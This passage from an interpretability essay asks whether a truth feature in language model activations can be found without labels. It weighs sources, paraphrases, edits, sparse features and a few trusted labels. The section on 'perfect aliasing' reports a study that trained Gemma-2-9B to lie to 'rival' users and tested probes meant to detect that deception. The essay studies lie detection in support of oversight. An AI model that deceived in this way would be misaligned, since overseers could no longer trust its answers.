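An auxiliary variable can avoid some of these problems, and the most natural candidate is the source of a text. For example, an encyclopaedia contains a larger share of true statements than a rumour forum. The theorems of nonlinear ICA with an auxiliary variable would let a researcher use such differences without labelling individual statements.

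*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A model might therefore represent truth because detecting that a text is unreliable helps it predict the rest.

They showed this with sequences of four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that can tell from the first attribute which case applies can lower its loss on the second by up to the binary entropy of ρ, which is 1 bit if ρ is 0.5 and about 0.08 bits if it is 0.99. Small transformers trained on such sequences first memorised the correct attributes and later learned to separate true from false sequences linearly.

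So a truth feature can arise without anyone rewarding the model for truth. But in this experiment, a "true" attribute is the one that usually follows the subject in the training data. If most texts repeated a misconception, the same mechanism would produce a feature that tracks the misconception. In the simplest version of the model, true and false sequences separated even when all the training sequences were true, so differences between sources are not essential there.

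To test the idea on real text, Ravfogel and colleagues used news articles in which annotators had marked how certain each mentioned event was. Of the events labelled with certainty, 2.09 per cent were false. Among pairs of events from the same article, both were false in 0.09 per cent, about twice the rate expected by chance. So if one event in an article is false, the chance that another is false rises from about 2 to about 4 per cent.

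This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the labels follow FactBank, a scheme that records whether an event happened according to the text. An accurate report that two companies did not merge would count as a false event. The result may therefore reflect differences in how often articles mention things that did not happen, rather than in how often they are wrong.

Even if sources differ in reliability, they also differ in formality, spelling and topic. The method recovers every factor that changes enough, so the researcher has to know which change corresponds to truth. Suppose someone assembles three collections with the following shares of statements.

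| Collection | True | Widely believed |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedia entries | 95% | 90% |
| Popular misconceptions, with a few true statements | 10% | 80% |
| Surprising facts, with a few false statements | 90% | 20% |

A recovered factor that is positive for 95, 10 and 90 per cent of the statements in the three collections is truth. One that is positive for 5, 90 and 10 per cent is truth with its sign reversed, and one that is positive for 90, 80 and 20 per cent is common belief. The shares therefore identify both the factor and its sign. The algorithm doesn't need labels for individual statements, but whoever assembles the collections has to know a good deal about truth.

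The theorems also require the mixing to stay the same across sources. Poulis and colleagues found that adding a single question can rotate the truth direction by almost 90 degrees. Moving from an encyclopaedia to a forum changes far more of the context. Vicidomini found that the truth direction varies with the category of fact. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports changes even within one conversation. If the direction differs between sources, the method could follow one feature in the first source and a different one in the second.

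The standard theorems also require truth and common belief to be independent within each collection, which is unlikely. Methods from causal representation learning allow dependence, but they usually assume that only one mechanism differs between environments. In the example, both the share of true statements and the way people judge them change.

### Paraphrases, translations and edits

Translations and paraphrases change the wording of a statement but keep its truth value. Bürger and colleagues translated 50 statements from each of six topics into German, along with their negations. Their classifier, trained only on English statements, was a few percentage points less accurate on the German ones, so the general truth direction seems to carry over between the two languages.

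However, translations, like paraphrases, keep a statement's topic, its polarity and whether most people believe it. Methods that compare views would therefore recover truth only as part of a block with these other properties.

A researcher could instead edit a statement so that only its truth value changes. Replacing "star" with "planet" in "The Sun is a star" does this, but only because the original statement is true. Replacing "comet" with "planet" in "The Sun is a comet" would leave the statement false.

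Vicidomini proves that the method doesn't require knowing which statement in each pair is true. If d is the difference between the two activations, swapping the statements turns d into −d but doesn't change ddᵀ, the matrix from which the method computes its direction. One further piece of information fixes the sign for all the pairs. Vicidomini acknowledges, however, that writing the pairs requires knowing the facts.

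Logic can guarantee that exactly one statement in a pair is true even if nobody knows which, as with "A is heavier than B" and "B is heavier than A" when the weights differ. But these pairs have the same weakness as contrast pairs, because a consistent Alice also accepts exactly one statement in each.

Even a researcher who knows which statements are true cannot tell a truth feature from a common-belief feature if every edit changes both truth and common belief. Most people reject "The Sun is a planet" and accept "The Sun is a star", so the difference between these statements could reflect either feature. The researcher would need a pair in which only one statement is true but most people accept both or reject both.

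The reverse problem can arise with TruthfulQA, where many of the false answers are popular misconceptions. Rajendran and colleagues assume in their analysis of truthfulness that a true and a false answer to the same question differ only in truthfulness. They also observe that the difference between the activations of one such pair can shift other concepts. Averaging over many pairs removes these shifts if they vary from pair to pair. But if the false answers are usually the popular ones, the average difference points away from common belief as well as towards truth.

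The pairs also have the same salience problem as CCS. In the formula with g and h, a true and a false affirmative statement about the same topic differ by 2(g + h), and two negated ones differ by 2(g − h). If both kinds of pair are equally common and g and h are perpendicular, the pairs differ most overall along the longer of g and h.

When Vicidomini mixed affirmative and negated pairs, the resulting direction had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with h and 0.157 with g. If the affirmative and negated truth directions were equally long, the reported angle between them implies that h was about one and a half times as long as g. A researcher who took the resulting direction for the truth direction would have been wrong about nearly all the negated statements.

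### Sparse features

Sparse methods allow factors to be correlated, so they might separate truth from common belief where ICA cannot. But they are poorly suited to truth, because they favour features that are usually absent or unchanged, and truth has a value for every statement. Given the topic-specific features that Bürger and colleagues found, a sparse autoencoder might also learn separate latents for truth about cities, animals and inventors.

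If a sparse method did return one latent for truth and another for common belief, the researcher would still have to tell them apart, usually by reading the texts in which each latent is most active. If truth and common belief agreed on 90 per cent of statements, about 18 of 20 statements that activate the common-belief latent would be true, and there is a 12 per cent chance that all 20 would be. The two latents would look much the same to anyone who could not identify the few false statements.

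The score Joshi and colleagues use to evaluate sparse shift autoencoders also doesn't measure whether coordinates can be named without labels, because it uses labels to match concepts with coordinates. A method could therefore score perfectly even if nobody could tell without labels which coordinate represented truth.

### Rivals that agree with truth on every example

Labels don't solve the naming problem if another feature agrees with truth on every labelled example. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing and studies it in a simple game. A system prompt gives the model a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the bit. The model should tell the truth to an ally and give the opposite value to a rival. It answers with a letter whose meaning changes from trial to trial, so the letter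 alone does not reveal the bit.

When the user is an ally, the game prescribes the true bit as the answer, so a probe trained on these trials to predict the truth is the same as one trained to predict the prescribed answer. When the user is a rival, the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for truth and for the prescribed answer add up to 1.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it answered falsely in every trial with a rival, then compared two probes on the final layer. The first, trained only on trials with allies, had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on new trials with rivals, averaged over three training runs of the model. The second, trained on trials with both allies and rivals, had an AUROC of 1.000 in all three runs.

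The score of 0.006 means that the probe ranked the trials almost perfectly in reverse, as a probe for the prescribed answer would. It does not show that the model had stopped representing the truth.

If r is +1 for an ally and −1 for a rival, the prescribed answer is t·r, just as with negation t·p is the truth value of a statement without its "not". Truth is not a linear function of t·r and r, so a linear probe could not recover it from those two alone. The mixed probe's perfect score therefore shows that truth itself is also linearly readable.

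The direction a probe learns is hard to predict from its training data. In five models that had learned to deceive rivals almost always, probes trained on allies scored between 0.000 and 0.056. But in two models that gave every rival the same answer, whatever the bit, the probes scored 0.815 and 0.969. Jayabahu varied the system prompt of Llama 3.1 8B and trained a new probe on allies for each of 14 prompts. These probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on rivals, while a single probe trained on one reference prompt and kept fixed scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same trials. For one prompt, both the new probe and the fixed one classified held-out trials with allies perfectly, but on rivals the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986.

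These experiments are limited as evidence about truth features. Both probes used truth labels, and the mixed probe had about 700 training examples while the other had about 350. Jayabahu did not compare them with equal amounts of data, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from breaking the aliasing. The mixed probe also needs labelled examples of deception, which nobody has for a model they have not yet caught deceiving.

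According to Jayabahu, the most important limit is that the prompt states the bit, so the probe may read a stored copy of the input. In a variant where the model had to infer the bit by comparing two numbers, the mixed probe was at chance up to layer 16 of Gemma-2-9B and reached 1.000 in later layers. This makes simple copying less likely, but the model in that test deceived only some of the rivals.

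Reading a feature also doesn't show that the model uses it. In the Gemma model trained to deceive, adding the mixed probe's direction to the activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at the strengths tested.

These results also matter for searches without labels. If the data include only situations in which the model should answer truthfully, the true bit and the prescribed answer always have the same value. The prescribed answer then satisfies every condition on those values that the true bit satisfies. More data of the same kind cannot separate the two, so the researcher has to include situations in which they differ.

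### A short list and a few trusted labels

The search for a truth feature doesn't have to be fully unsupervised. An unlabelled method could narrow the candidates to a short list, and a few trusted labels could then identify the truth feature. This would need far fewer labels than training a probe from scratch.

The number of labels needed to single out a truth feature depends on how often rival features agree with truth. A rival that agrees with truth on a share q of statements matches all n randomly chosen labels with probability qⁿ.

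| Rival agrees with truth on | Chance of fitting 10 labels | Labels that reduce the chance below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of statements | 0.1% | 7 |
| 90% | 35% | 44 |
| 99% | 90% | 459 |
| 100% | 100% | no number is enough |

The number of rivals matters much less. If 1,000 rivals each agree with truth on 90 per cent of statements, the chance that any of them matches all of 110 labels is below 1 per cent. The researcher needs fewer labels if they are for statements on which the candidates disagree. One statement on which truth and common belief differ is enough to decide between them, provided that someone knows whether it is true.

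Choosing the feature's sign takes comparatively few labels. If the recovered feature is right about 90 per cent of statements, a single label gives the wrong sign in 10 per cent of cases, and a majority vote over five labels does so in about 0.9 per cent. *How well do truth probes generalise*, a comparison of truth probes, used labels to choose the sign of its unsupervised probes. It also used them to limit some questions to one true and one false answer, so the method depended on labels in a less obvious way too.

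The reply works well against rivals that the researcher can identify, such as wording. *How High Is 0.6?* recommends comparing every probe with a floor, the score that simple features of the input already achieve. A candidate that does not beat that floor should not count as a truth feature just because it fits the labels.

But the list also has to contain truth, and Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a list of features resembling truth would be short. A feature chosen on easy statements also might not follow truth on hard ones. Poulis and colleagues found that directions learned from simple facts transferred poorly to statements about counting, although a separate probe could partly detect whether those statements were true.

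The hardest alternative to rule out is a feature for what the labeller believes, because a label records what its writer thinks is true. If the model has a feature for what a careful expert would say, that feature fits all of the expert's labels, including the mistaken ones. A truth feature would fit slightly worse, because it would not match the mistaken labels. The labels are again perfectly aliased with the expert's belief, and this would matter most on questions that experts cannot answer, where a truth feature would be most useful.

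Labels that were wrong and later corrected could separate truth from the labeller's belief. For example, a physicist in 1890 might have labelled "the luminiferous aether exists" as true, so today's labels separate truth from that physicist's belief, but not from the beliefs of today's physicists. That would require questions on which experts are wrong now but will later learn the answer, and on which the model already represents the right answer. A short list with trusted labels is therefore a practical way to exclude known rivals, such as Alice's opinion or common belief, but it cannot exclude the labeller's belief until those corrections are available.

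The table compares the conditions on the three tasks and lists what each one requires the researcher to know.

| Condition | Separates truth? | Names it? | Fixes the sign? | Required knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence and linear mixing | For some simple facts, but not if truth and common belief are correlated | No, except against t·p | No | That the factors are independent |
| Sources with different shares of true statements | If the shares vary enough and the truth direction stays fixed | Yes | Yes | How the share of true statements changes |
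| Paraphrases and translations | No, they recover the shared meaning as a block | No | No | Which texts have the same meaning |
| Statements and their negations | Not from a consistent opinion | No | No | Only the wording |
| Edits that change truth alone | Yes | Yes | With one more label | Whether the original statement is true |
| Sparse features | Possibly, even if the factors are correlated | No | No | Which concepts vary separately |
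| Labels from honest contexts only | Not from the prescribed answer | No | Only in those contexts | The truth in those contexts |
| A short list and trusted labels | Only if the method behind the list does | Yes, except against the labeller's belief | Yes | The truth where the candidates disagree |
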